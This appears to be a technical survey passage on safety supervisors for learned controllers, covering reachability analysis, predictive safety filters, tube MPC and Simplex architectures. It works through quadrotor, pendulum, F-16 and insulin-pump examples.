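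Even a full grid computation gives the value function only up to numerical error, so it is not quite a proof. Weekly and Bayen checked their solver against an existing one that uses the same scheme, and their safe set for a standard three-variable game came within 0.04 per cent of the reference cell count. This agreement is good evidence that the code is correct, but it does not bound the distance between the computed boundary and the true one. A strict guarantee therefore needs an additional margin for numerical error.

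### Splitting the system

Splitting a six-variable system into two three-variable parts shrinks the grid from a trillion entries to two million. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) does this without losing optimality for systems with a suitable structure, and demonstrates it on a three-variable car and a six-variable quadrotor. The later *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general method, in which the parts may share states, controls and disturbances and the computation is still orders of magnitude faster. Researchers have also used these techniques to analyse the ten-variable quadrotor.

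However, the second paper notes that the results can be slightly conservative under bounded adversarial disturbances. A robust supervisor is always designed for such disturbances, so its results may not be exact.

An older approach projects the system onto a few variables at a time. Suppose a drone has to avoid a box-shaped obstacle. It hits the box only if its horizontal and vertical positions both fall within the box's extent at the same time. One calculation finds the states from which the drone might not be able to avoid the horizontal extent, and another does the same for the vertical extent. Every unsafe state appears in both results, so the designer can treat the overlap as unsafe. But the overlap may also include states from which the drone would pass through the horizontal extent after one second and the vertical extent after three, and never touch the box. *On the distributed backward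 reachability problem for large scale systems* (2021) reviews several such methods and describes them as still limited in the systems they can handle, in how conservative their results are, or in both.

Designers can also cut the links between parts of the model and treat a missing variable as a disturbance. For example, when a quadrotor tilts, less of its thrust points upwards. To leave tilt out of the vertical model, a designer can assume that it never exceeds 20 degrees. At full thrust, a 20-degree tilt reduces upward acceleration by about 0.95 m/s². Adding this to the original disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² raises the stopping height at 3 m/s from 1.0 to about 1.27 metres. The guarantee holds as long as the tilt stays within its limit, but the supervisor intervenes earlier than necessary when the craft is level.

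The number of variables grows with each added vehicle. One remedy in Bansal's tutorial is to rank the vehicles, so that each treats those above it as moving obstacles. Safety is then easier to compute because nobody has to analyse the whole fleet at once, but the fixed ranking rules out plans in which the vehicles make way for each other more flexibly.

### Doing without the grid

Splitting a system shrinks the grid, and other methods need no grid. For linear systems, the generalised Hopf formula expresses the value at a single state as an optimisation problem, so the supervisor can compute $V$ only at the states where it needs it. Bansal and colleagues mention that the optimisation may need several starting points, so the computed value can be wrong if the search misses the true minimum. Later work extends the formula to nonlinear systems by treating the error of a linear approximation as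 another adversary. According to Weekly and Bayen, this gives conservative guarantees in high dimensions.

Neural networks can approximate $V$ for still larger systems, but the approximation alone does not guarantee safety. An error of 10 centimetres in the wrong direction is enough to classify a quadrotor as safe when it can no longer be kept safe. The errors of the decomposition methods are less dangerous because they can make the supervisor too cautious but cannot make it accept an unsafe state.

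A designer can also settle for a safe set smaller than the maximal one. Control barrier functions define such a set with a formula. Another way is to choose a fallback policy first and accept whatever set of states it can keep safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three supervisors of this second type. Its main example has only four variables, few enough to compute the maximal set as well, and the paper plots that set alongside the ones the fallback policy yields. One of the three supervisors checks whether the fallback policy can reach a small terminal set within a fixed time, and allowing more time enlarges the safe set.

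How much this loses depends on the fallback policy. For the descending quadrotor, full thrust loses nothing because it is the optimal policy. If the designer chose 80 per cent thrust to spare the motors, the guaranteed braking would drop from 4.5 to about 1.3 m/s². Stopping a 3 m/s descent would then take almost 3.4 metres, so the supervisor would forbid descending that fast anywhere in the room.

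## Planning the fallback at run time

A supervisor does not need a precomputed safe set if, at each step, it plans a short sequence of actions that ends in a terminal set, a small region where a known policy keeps the machine safe forever. For a quadrotor, this could be a hover at mid-height.

Planning one trajectory takes the place of filling in a grid, so the cost no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In exchange, the supervisor has to solve an optimisation problem within every control step. (A simpler design simulates a single fixed fallback policy and optimises nothing.)

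### Plan ahead, act once, plan again

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a method for choosing actions by planning repeatedly. At each step the controller measures the state $x$ and looks for the $N$ actions with the lowest predicted cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathcal{U}.$$

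Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, such as the distance from a target plus the energy used. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted states, those outside the failure set, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions the motors can deliver, and $N$ is the horizon. The controller applies only the first action, measures the new state and solves the problem again with the horizon shifted one step forward. Replanning from the measured state corrects for errors in the model's prediction of it.

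A plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a state where a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs about 56 metres to stop. If it plans one second ahead, the wall doesn't constrain the plan until the car is within 30 metres of it. By then a crash is unavoidable, and soon no plan satisfies the constraints.

A planning problem is feasible if it has a solution, and recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees one at the next step. The car's problem is not recursively feasible. The standard remedy is to require the plan to end in a set of states $\mathcal{T}$, called the terminal set. If $\mathcal{T}$ contains only standstill, the car must always drive slowly enough to stop within the horizon. A one-second horizon limits its speed to 8 m/s, and driving at 30 m/s requires a horizon of at least 3.75 seconds.

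A supervisor can often use a shorter planning horizon than a controller that also has to drive well. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* that a fairly short plan is enough to check that a car can brake to a low speed, whereas comfortable, foresighted driving requires a much longer one. They therefore plan only for safety and leave performance to the learned controller.

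### A tube around the plan

The plan ignores disturbances, so the real machine will drift away from it. The simplest example is a system with one state and one action,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where the state must stay within ±1, the action within ±0.3, and the disturbance $w_k$ within ±0.1. The plan consists of states $z_k$ and actions $v_k$ with $z_{k+1} = z_k + v_k$. If the machine simply carried out the planned actions, the error could grow by 0.1 at every step. After ten steps it could be as large as 1, and no plan of that length would be safe.

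Feedback prevents this. Instead of $v_k$, the machine applies

$$u_k = v_k - 0.5\,(x_k - z_k),$$

which pushes it back towards the plan by half the current error. Writing $e_k = x_k - z_k$ for the error and subtracting the two equations of motion gives

$$e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + w_k.$$

If the error is at most 0.2, half of it is at most 0.1, and the disturbance adds at most another 0.1, so the next error is also at most 0.2. The real state therefore stays within 0.2 of the planned state for any disturbance within the bound. This band around the plan is the tube.

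The plan must leave room for the tube. To keep the real state within ±1, the planned state has to stay within ±0.8. The feedback can use up to half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the planned action has to stay within ±0.2. This is called constraint tightening, and it gets expensive as the disturbance grows:

| Disturbance bound | Tube half-width | Limit on planned state | Limit on planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
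| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last row, the feedback may need the actuator's entire range, so the plan has no control authority left and can only stand still. There is no robust safe set with a bound above 0.3.

For a linear model $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with a feedback matrix $K$, the tube's cross-section $\mathcal{E}$ contains $(A+BK)e + w$ for every error $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$ and every disturbance $w$ within the bound. The tightened limits are $\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E}$ for the planned states and $\mathcal{U}\ominus K\mathcal{E}$ for the planned actions, where $\mathcal{S}\ominus\mathcal{T}$ is the set of points that stay in $\mathcal{S}$ when any element of $\mathcal{T}$ is added to them.

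### From planner to supervisor

To make a supervisor out of this planner, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, replaced the cost of the task with the distance between the action $u_L$ that the learned controller proposes and the action $u$ that the machine will carry out:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{z_0,\ldots,z_N,\;v_0,\ldots,v_{N-1}} \;& \|u_L - u\| \\
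\text{subject to}\quad & z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, \\
& z_i \in \mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{E}, \quad v_i \in \mathcal{U}\ominus K\mathcal{E}, \\
& z_N \in \mathcal{T}\ominus\mathcal{E}, \\
& x - z_0 \in \mathcal{E}, \quad u = v_0 + K(x - z_0).
\end{aligned}$$

If a valid plan begins with $u_L$, the distance is zero and the supervisor applies $u_L$ unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest action that begins a valid plan. The plan can start anywhere within one tube's width of the measured state $x$, which gives the optimiser more freedom.

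In the one-variable example with a disturbance bound of 0.1, let the terminal set be the states within ±0.2, so that every plan has to end at zero. The machine is at 0.7, and the learned controller proposes +0.3. What the supervisor does depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | States with a valid plan | Action applied at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 steps | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 5 steps or more | −1 to 1 | +0.15 |
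| Maximal robust safe set, for comparison | −1 to 1 | +0.2 |

With a three-step horizon, the plan has to return to zero so quickly that the supervisor reverses an action it only needed to reduce. With five steps, the supervisor comes close to the best possible one. The remaining gap of 0.05 comes from the tube, and a longer horizon does not close it.

### Why a plan now means a plan later

The guarantee rests on recursive feasibility. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove it for the case where a policy $\sigma$ can keep the planned state inside the terminal set while respecting the tightened limits. Suppose the problem has a solution at step $k$, with planned states $z_0^*, \ldots, z_N^*$. For step $k+1$, drop the first state and add one at the end:

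$$z_1^*,\; z_2^*,\; \ldots,\; z_N^*,\; Az_N^* + B\sigma(z_N^*).$$

This shifted plan meets every constraint. The real state at step $k+1$ lies within the tube around $z_1^*$, because the feedback keeps the error in $\mathcal{E}$. The states up to $z_{N-1}^*$ already meet the tightened limits, and $z_N^*$ meets them because it lies in the terminal set. The policy $\sigma$ keeps the added state in that set. The problem at step $k+1$ therefore has at least one solution, and by induction it has one at every later step.

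With a horizon of three, the planned states in the example are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. After the action of −0.2, the machine is between 0.4 and 0.6. The shifted plan is 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and its first state is within 0.2 of the machine anywhere in that range.

The states for which the problem has a solution therefore form a robust safe set. The supervisor doesn't need a description of this set, since it can check whether a state is in the set by trying to solve the problem from that state.

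The argument assumes that the tube has the same width at both steps. If the supervisor raised its disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.15 mid-flight, planned actions could no longer exceed 0.15, and an old plan that moves by 0.2 per step would become invalid. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), which adapts the bound during operation, therefore lists recursive feasibility as an assumption that the designer must verify. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) bases the tightening on error bounds estimated from data, so recursive feasibility holds only with some probability.

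The feasibility theorem in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of induction and bounds the size of the commands. If that bound exceeds what the actuators can deliver, the designer has to check separately that the actuators never reach their limits.

### When the problem has no solution

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a looser kind of terminal set. A known policy must keep the machine within its constraints from every state in the set, but the machine may leave the set temporarily. For example, a hanging pendulum might have to stay within 60 degrees of vertical on one side, with a terminal set of all states within 30 degrees of vertical and slower than 30 degrees per second. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still moving outwards leaves this set, even though it will swing back well before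 60. Such sets are easier to find, but the last step of the shifted plan may fail, which can make the problem infeasible.

Their algorithm covers this case by storing the last valid plan:

1. If the problem has a solution, apply its action and store the plan.
2. If it has none, and the last solution is $j$ steps old with $j < N$, apply $v_j^* + K(x - z_j^*)$, the next action of the stored plan with feedback.
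3. If the stored plan has run out, use the terminal policy.

The supervisor returns to the first case as soon as the problem has a solution again. A machine that starts in the terminal set without a valid plan uses the terminal policy from the beginning.

The safety proof covers three cases. While the problem is feasible, the next state is within the tube around a planned state that meets the tightened limits. During the following $N-1$ steps without a solution, the state stays within the tube around the stored plan, which meets the same limits. After that, the machine is in the terminal set, where the terminal policy keeps it safe. The machine therefore stays safe even when the problem is infeasible, as long as the disturbance has stayed within its bound.

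If the bound fails, the real state may leave the tube, and the proof no longer covers even the stored plan. The doctoral thesis *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods* (2025) adds mechanisms that bring the system back within its constraints after an unexpected disturbance pushes it outside them.

### A weight on a spring

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the supervisor in simulation on a weight attached to a spring and a damper. The position had to stay within ±1, the velocity between −0.4 and 1, and the force within ±2.5. The model's mass, spring and damper values were off by 20 per cent. The proposed action was a sum of two sine waves, designed to produce informative measurements of the system. Without the supervisor, these actions broke the constraints within the first few steps. The supervisor, using a horizon of 20 steps, kept the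 weight within its limits and changed the actions only near the edge of the safe set.

The published matrices give a tube that extends about 0.15 to either side in position and 0.29 in velocity. The feedback reserves about 1.4 of the 2.5 units of force, which leaves only about 1.1 for the plan.

The tube was also not proven to cover every possible disturbance, although the theorem assumes that it does. Its designers fitted it to 600 measurements sampled uniformly from the simulated system and put the probability of full coverage at 0.97. Uniform sampling is easy in simulation, but on a physical machine it would mean visiting many states before a supervisor was available to make that safe.

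In a second simulation, with a horizon of ten, the supervisor enlarged the terminal set during operation. For a linear system with convex constraints, any weighted average of two valid plans is also valid. The supervisor can therefore add the states of its earlier plans to the terminal set, along with all the states between them. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered a large part of the state space. Enlarging the set makes the supervisor less conservative without new knowledge of the disturbance, but only around states the system has already visited.

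The paper argues that the method suits large systems because fast solvers for such problems already exist. Its examples have only two state variables, so they do not test this claim.

### Nonlinear systems, and what the probability refers to

In a companion paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the method to nonlinear systems under the name "predictive safety filter". A tube of constant width is hard to compute for such systems, so they tighten the constraints a little more at each planned step. With the limits scaled to 1, the planned state at step $i$ has to stay within $1 - \epsilon_i$, where

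$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

$\epsilon$ is the margin for one step. $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly some feedback policy could bring the system back to a nearby planned trajectory; smaller values mean faster recovery. The supervisor never uses this policy, but its existence is enough for the proof because it shows that a valid plan remains for the optimiser to find. If no plan of full length exists, the supervisor tries a horizon one step shorter, then two steps shorter, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set.

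The plan must also stay in regions where the model is accurate enough. A statistical model can estimate its own uncertainty for each state and action, and the supervisor rejects plans that pass through regions where this uncertainty is too large. As data accumulate, these regions shrink and the learned controller can act more freely.

The theorem covers a chosen probability level $p_S$. For every margin $\epsilon$ there is some maximum model error such that, if the supervisor enforces that maximum and finds a plan at the start,

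$$P\big(x_k \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } u_k \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } k \ge 0\big) \ge p_S.$$

This guarantee covers the whole future at once, unlike a probability per step. The system in this theorem has no random noise, only unknown parameters, so the probability refers to whether the model's stated uncertainty is correct. If $p_S$ is 95 per cent, the uncertainty estimate has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is right, the system stays safe indefinitely.

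However, the theorem only establishes that a suitable maximum error exists and does not give its value. To find one, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest running many simulations and lowering the permitted error until none of them breaks the tightened constraints. This is a reasonable way to tune a supervisor, but passing the simulations does not prove that the supervisor is safe.

They also tuned their own example by sampling. A simulated pendulum with a weak motor had to learn to swing from hanging down to standing upright at 180 degrees, without going beyond 185 degrees on one side or 60 on the other. The terminal set was the one described above, with the motor off. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a constraint. The supervisor intervened less often as the model improved. Without the supervisor, the same learning policy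 broke the constraints.

The horizon was 20 steps, with $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$. The margin was 2 per cent at the first planned step and 36 per cent at the nineteenth, where it reduced the limit from 185 degrees to about 118. With a horizon of 58 steps, the margin would exceed 100 per cent and no plan could exist. A longer horizon therefore does not always help, because it gives the system more steps to return to the terminal set but also requires larger margins.

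The later work by Wabersich and colleagues allows random noise, even if it is unbounded. Normally such noise can push the system to a state with no valid plan. They avoid this by continuing each plan from the previous planned state instead of restarting it near the measured one. The constraints then do not involve the noise, so the planning problem always stays feasible. However, the guarantee is weaker because it limits the probability of a violation only at each individual step. Loss of feasibility also can no longer serve as a warning, because the planner can have a valid plan while the real machine is outside its limits.

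### One model for performance, another for safety

An older way to combine learning with a robust planner does without a separate learned controller. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, give the planner two models of the same machine:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{learned:}\quad & \tilde{x}_{i+1} = A\tilde{x}_i + Bu_i + \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}_i, u_i), \\
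\text{approximate:}\quad & \bar{x}_{i+1} = A\bar{x}_i + Bu_i.
\end{aligned}$$

Both models start from the measured state and receive the same actions. The term $\mathcal{O}$ is a correction learned from data, which can be anything from a few adjusted coefficients to a neural network. The planner computes the cost from the learned model and checks the constraints on the approximate model, with a tube wide enough for the known bound on the approximate model's error. The tube starts at zero width because the plan starts at the measured state. In the one-variable example, its half-width would be 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, approaching 0.2.

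The feasibility proof again uses a shifted plan, and it holds however good or bad the learned correction is. A bad correction leads to a poor choice of plan, but all the available plans are safe.

Aswani's group gives two reasons for checking the constraints with the approximate model instead of the better, learned one. The learned model may be wrong, and its worst-case error bound is larger than the approximate model's. If the approximate model can be off by 0.1 and the learned correction can be anything up to 0.1, the two together can be off by 0.2. In the example, this would double the tube and halve the action available to the plan.

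The method's best safety evidence comes from experiments on a quadrotor. The experimenters deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so it learned a wrong model, and the planner still kept the aircraft from hitting the ground. When learning worked normally, the quadrotor overshot less and settled faster than under predictive control without learning. It also coped with the changed airflow near the floor and caught ping-pong balls a person threw to it.

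The same approach controlled heating and cooling on the Berkeley campus. In a single room, it used up to 30 per cent less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 per cent less on cooler ones. In a seven-storey building, a variant saved 1.5 megawatt-hours a day on average. These figures provide little evidence about safety. Because the room's baseline was an ordinary thermostat, that comparison also does not separate the benefit of learning from that of planning ahead.

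In a simulated jet-engine compressor, the two-model planner reached the target state faster than a planner with only the linear model. It did as well as a planner with the full nonlinear equations, which an engineer would first have to write down. The two-model planner took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 for the linear planner and 0.4 for the nonlinear one.

In this scheme, the planner chooses every action and learning only improves its model. The scheme therefore does not supervise an arbitrary controller, and the task has to be expressed as a cost that the planner can calculate in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger cite this limitation in favour of their own supervisor, which accepts actions from any source. One such source is reinforcement learning, which can use a reward that is measurable only after the fact and so cannot be part of a planner's optimisation problem.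 However, their supervisor's objective is only to change the current action as little as possible, so it takes no account of how the task will proceed. The two-model planner handles the task and the constraints together over the whole horizon.

### Solving only when necessary

Solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too much for a small on-board computer. In *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues, 2023), the supervisor first simulates the learned controller for $N$ steps on the model. If the simulated trajectory meets the tightened constraints and ends in the terminal set, it is a valid plan, and the supervisor passes the action without optimising. It solves the planning problem only if this check fails, which engineers call an event-triggered scheme. The supervisor must be able to query the controller about states the system has not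 reached yet, so the check would not work for a human pilot.

The supervisor is robust to any bounded disturbance, but it calculates its margins as if no feedback corrects errors along the plan, so the margins grow with the worst-case spreading of errors. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, an error could grow by a factor of 1.205 per step, so a 20-step plan required a margin almost 200 times the size of the disturbance. That margin was workable for a disturbance of 0.00005, but for one of 0.00145 it would have taken about 0.29 off each end of a permitted range 0.8 wide. The experimenters shortened the horizon to six steps for this case, and the supervisor kept the water levels closer to the terminal set than before.

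The task was to follow changing target levels while keeping both tanks between 0.2 and 1. With the smaller disturbance, the learned controller alone broke the limits three times. With the supervisor, it stayed within them, and the optimiser ran only when the levels came close to a limit. With the larger disturbance, the supervisor ran 66.0 per cent faster than an earlier predictive filter, and the earlier filter let a tank slightly exceed its limits. The triggering may not account for all of the speedup, because the earlier filter solves two optimisation problems per step and the new one solves at most one.

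The method saved no computation in a simulated building. The learned controller minimised heating, so it held the temperature at the edge of the comfort range, and the check failed at every step. When a controller kept a simpler system near the middle of its permitted band, the optimiser ran only during the first few steps. The saving therefore depends on how close to the limits the learned controller operates, and an efficient controller often operates close to them.

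Shaw Cortez's group did not prove that the terminal sets in these examples meet the theorem's condition. For the tanks, they tested the condition on a grid of 10,000 states. For the building, they assumed it, reasoning that a heating system can be expected to hold a room within a degree of its target. They describe constructing such sets for time-varying systems as an open problem.

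## Switching to the fallback and back

Wabersich and Zeilinger's supervisor replaces a rejected action with the nearest one that begins a valid plan. In an older and simpler design, the supervisor allows the proposed action if every possible next state lies in the robust safe set, and otherwise switches to the fallback policy. This rule requires no optimisation, but designers still have to decide how to check the condition, what to do if they cannot verify the fallback policy in advance, and when to return control to the learned controller.

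### One step of the rule

A quadrotor is 1.5 metres above the floor and descending at 3 m/s. Full thrust provides $a = 6$ m/s² of braking, the disturbance can reach $\delta = 1.5$ m/s² in either direction, and the supervisor checks every tenth of a second. The fallback policy, full thrust, works as long as the craft is no lower than its stopping height, $v^2/2(a-\delta)$. For each proposed command, the supervisor computes the worst state the craft could be in at the next check:

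| Proposed command | Speed (m/s) | Height left (m) | Height needed (m) | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel gravity (hold speed) | 3.15 | 1.19 | 1.10 | The proposed one |
| No thrust (free fall) | 4.13 | 1.14 | 1.90 | Full thrust |

The two commands leave the craft at heights within 5 centimetres of each other, so a supervisor that checked only altitude could not distinguish them. Free fall is dangerous because the added speed raises the stopping height by 80 centimetres.

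### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the classic software form of this rule. Engineers first used it to safely upgrade running control systems, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp et al., 2025). Simplex consists of an unverified "advanced controller", a simple verified "baseline controller" as the fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. The "recoverable region" is the set of states from which the fallback is proven to work.

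In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues list three ways to check whether a command could take the machine out of this region. If the model is deterministic, the decision module can simulate one step. If it is not, the module can compute all the states reachable within one step. The third and crudest way is to shrink the region by the furthest the machine could move in one step, and to switch to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This check ignores the proposed command, so in the example above it would treat free fall and holding speed alike.

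Most of the work comes before deployment, when engineers have to prove that the fallback works throughout the region. If the model and the constraints are linear, they can obtain both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a matrix inequality. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no comparably direct method for nonlinear systems. Maderbacher's group criticizes many papers on Simplex for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. When engineers do carry out the proof, the method usually overestimates how far the machine can stray, and these errors accumulate. The computed recoverable region is then too small, so the supervisor switches more often than necessary.

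Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge the region during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the fallback takes over. Meanwhile, the software tries to prove that the fallback would have worked from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state and all the states the fallback would reach from it join the region, and the supervisor accepts the same command next time. If it fails, the software looks for a "patch", a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. Fewer new proofs are needed over time, because the region grows around the states that this learned controller visits. Maderbacher and colleagues applied the method to an autonomous car on a race track.

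### Rapid alternation at the boundary

Suppose the quadrotor's learned controller keeps proposing the thrust that cancels gravity. The air is perfectly calm, but the supervisor still has to allow for a disturbance of 1.5 m/s². The last two columns show the result of each check and the command that follows:

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Speed (m/s) | Height left / needed (m) | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
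| 0.0 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.19 / 1.10 | Learned |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 3.0 | 0.89 / 1.10 | Full thrust |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 2.4 | 0.68 / 0.72 | Full thrust |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 0.53 / 0.42 | Learned |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.35 / 0.42 | Full thrust |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.26 / 0.20 | Learned |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.14 / 0.20 | Full thrust |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.11 / 0.06 | Learned |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.06 | Full thrust |
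| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.08 / 0.00 | Learned |

The craft comes to rest 9 centimetres above the floor, but control has switched between the learned controller and the fallback eight times in less than a second. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. It doesn't affect the guarantee, because every command either passed the check or came from the fallback, but it strains the motors and makes the ride jerky.

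The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning to the learned controller stricter than the condition for staying with it. Phan's group proposes two such return conditions. In the first, the supervisor simulates the learned controller and returns control to it only if it would pass every check for the next $T$ steps. The second requires the machine to be a set distance inside the switching boundary. In the example, using the first condition with $T = 5$ halves the number of switches to four. The descent takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.9 because the fallback brakes for longer at the start.

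The return condition cannot compromise safety, because the supervisor still checks each command after the switch back. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, the exact value of $T$ or of the distance made little difference.

However, a strict condition for switching back can keep the learned controller from ever regaining control. In one of their simulations, a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s drives through a field of obstacles. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle could be closer than 0.41 metres at the next check. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. In a corridor less than about 1.8 metres wide, the rover could never meet this condition, so the fallback would remain in control. This fallback brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on, without trying to reach the target.

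### Retraining the learned controller

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed an unsafe command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This was reasonable for a controller that never changes, since it would probably repeat its mistake in the same situation. Neural Simplex retrains the controller while it is disabled and returns control to it automatically.

While the fallback is in control, the learned controller runs in what the paper calls shadow mode. At every step, the software records the command the learned controller would have given and simulates its effect for one step. If the command would have taken the system out of the recoverable region, the controller receives a large negative reward. Otherwise, it receives the normal reward for the task. It does not learn to imitate the fallback, because that could reduce its performance. The penalty makes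 interventions rarer but would not guarantee safety on its own, so the guarantee depends on the switching rule.

The rover started 10,000 times from random positions, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of these runs. It was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run, and each step produced one retraining update. Phan's group then tested the learned controller without a supervisor from 1,000 starting positions:

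| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. The paper attributes this to retraining's focus on states the system actually visits. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the table gives little evidence of how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. After retraining, eight runs in 1,000 would still have needed the supervisor.

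The second case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The safe range for blood glucose was 4 to 11 mmol/L. A controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so the fallback turns off the pump. This protects only against low glucose, so the recoverable region is defined only in terms of low glucose, and the guarantee does not cover high glucose.

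The experimenters deliberately undertrained the controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a test from 1,000 starting states, the original controller always reached an unrecoverable state, and the retrained one never did. Phan's group leaves differences between the model and the real system to future work, so these results do not show how well the method would work for a patient who responds differently from the model.

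They also compared two ways of training a controller to balance a pendulum under supervision. In one, the learning algorithm received only the safe commands that replaced the controller's mistakes, while in the other it received the mistakes with a penalty attached. With both learning algorithms they tried, the controllers trained on corrected commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, typically after about 15 steps. The penalised controllers completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one. A controller trained without information about which of its proposals were overridden can therefore become entirely dependent on its supervisor.

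### Checking the commands instead of the policy

Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and an unverified planner extends it into a sequence. The supervisor checks whether this sequence is "permanently safe", meaning the machine stays out of the failure set while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. If the sequence passes, the supervisor stores it and applies its first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the supervisor continues with the previously stored sequence.

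The safety proof is a short induction. The stored sequence is permanently safe at the start, and the supervisor only replaces it with another permanently safe one. The proof doesn't require the learned controller or the planner to be correct. The designer must supply one safe sequence for the starting state, which is much easier than verifying a policy for every state the learned controller might reach.

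A supervisor that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second one, which they call transparency. The learned controller stays in control throughout if it only proposes commands that can be followed by a permanently safe sequence, if the planner always finds such a sequence, and if the supervisor always recognises it.

They tested the method on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. An autopilot steered each aircraft straight across. The fallback planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, so their advice could be wrong in larger groups. The supervisor had to maintain a separation of 1,500 feet; below 500 feet, the paper counts a near mid-air collision. The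 smallest separations were:

| Aircraft | Networks alone | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With 3 and 15 aircraft, the supervisor prevented dangerous encounters that the networks had caused or failed to avoid. With 4 aircraft, the networks were safe but turned the aircraft further off course than necessary, and the supervisor kept them closer to their direct routes. The 15-aircraft system has 240 state variables, far too many for a grid-based computation of the safe set.

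Checking 15 aircraft between decisions would probably require several processors or a faster simulator. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the supervisor made a decision every two seconds. A single processor could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft between decisions, but crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes almost two minutes. If the check did not finish in time, the aircraft would remain safe on their stored sequences but could not proceed with their task.

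Disturbances pose a more fundamental problem, because a fixed sequence of commands cannot react to them. If a quadrotor's last command is a constant thrust, a steady disturbance of 1.5 m/s² in one direction or the other will eventually drive it into the floor or the ceiling. No fixed sequence can keep the quadrotor safe permanently, although a policy that adjusts the thrust could easily do so. Mehmood's group suggests steering the system into a region where a simple feedback controller is provably stable, then letting that controller take over.

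In a second case study, with seven robots and 28 state variables, computing all the states that a 12-step sequence could lead to under bounded disturbances took about two milliseconds on a laptop. This shows that the check can be fast when it covers a short period, but not that the robots remain safe afterwards. The argument for permanent safety is that the robots end up on straight paths that do not cross, but disturbances that keep changing the robots' velocities could push them off those paths.

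### Robots that never arrive

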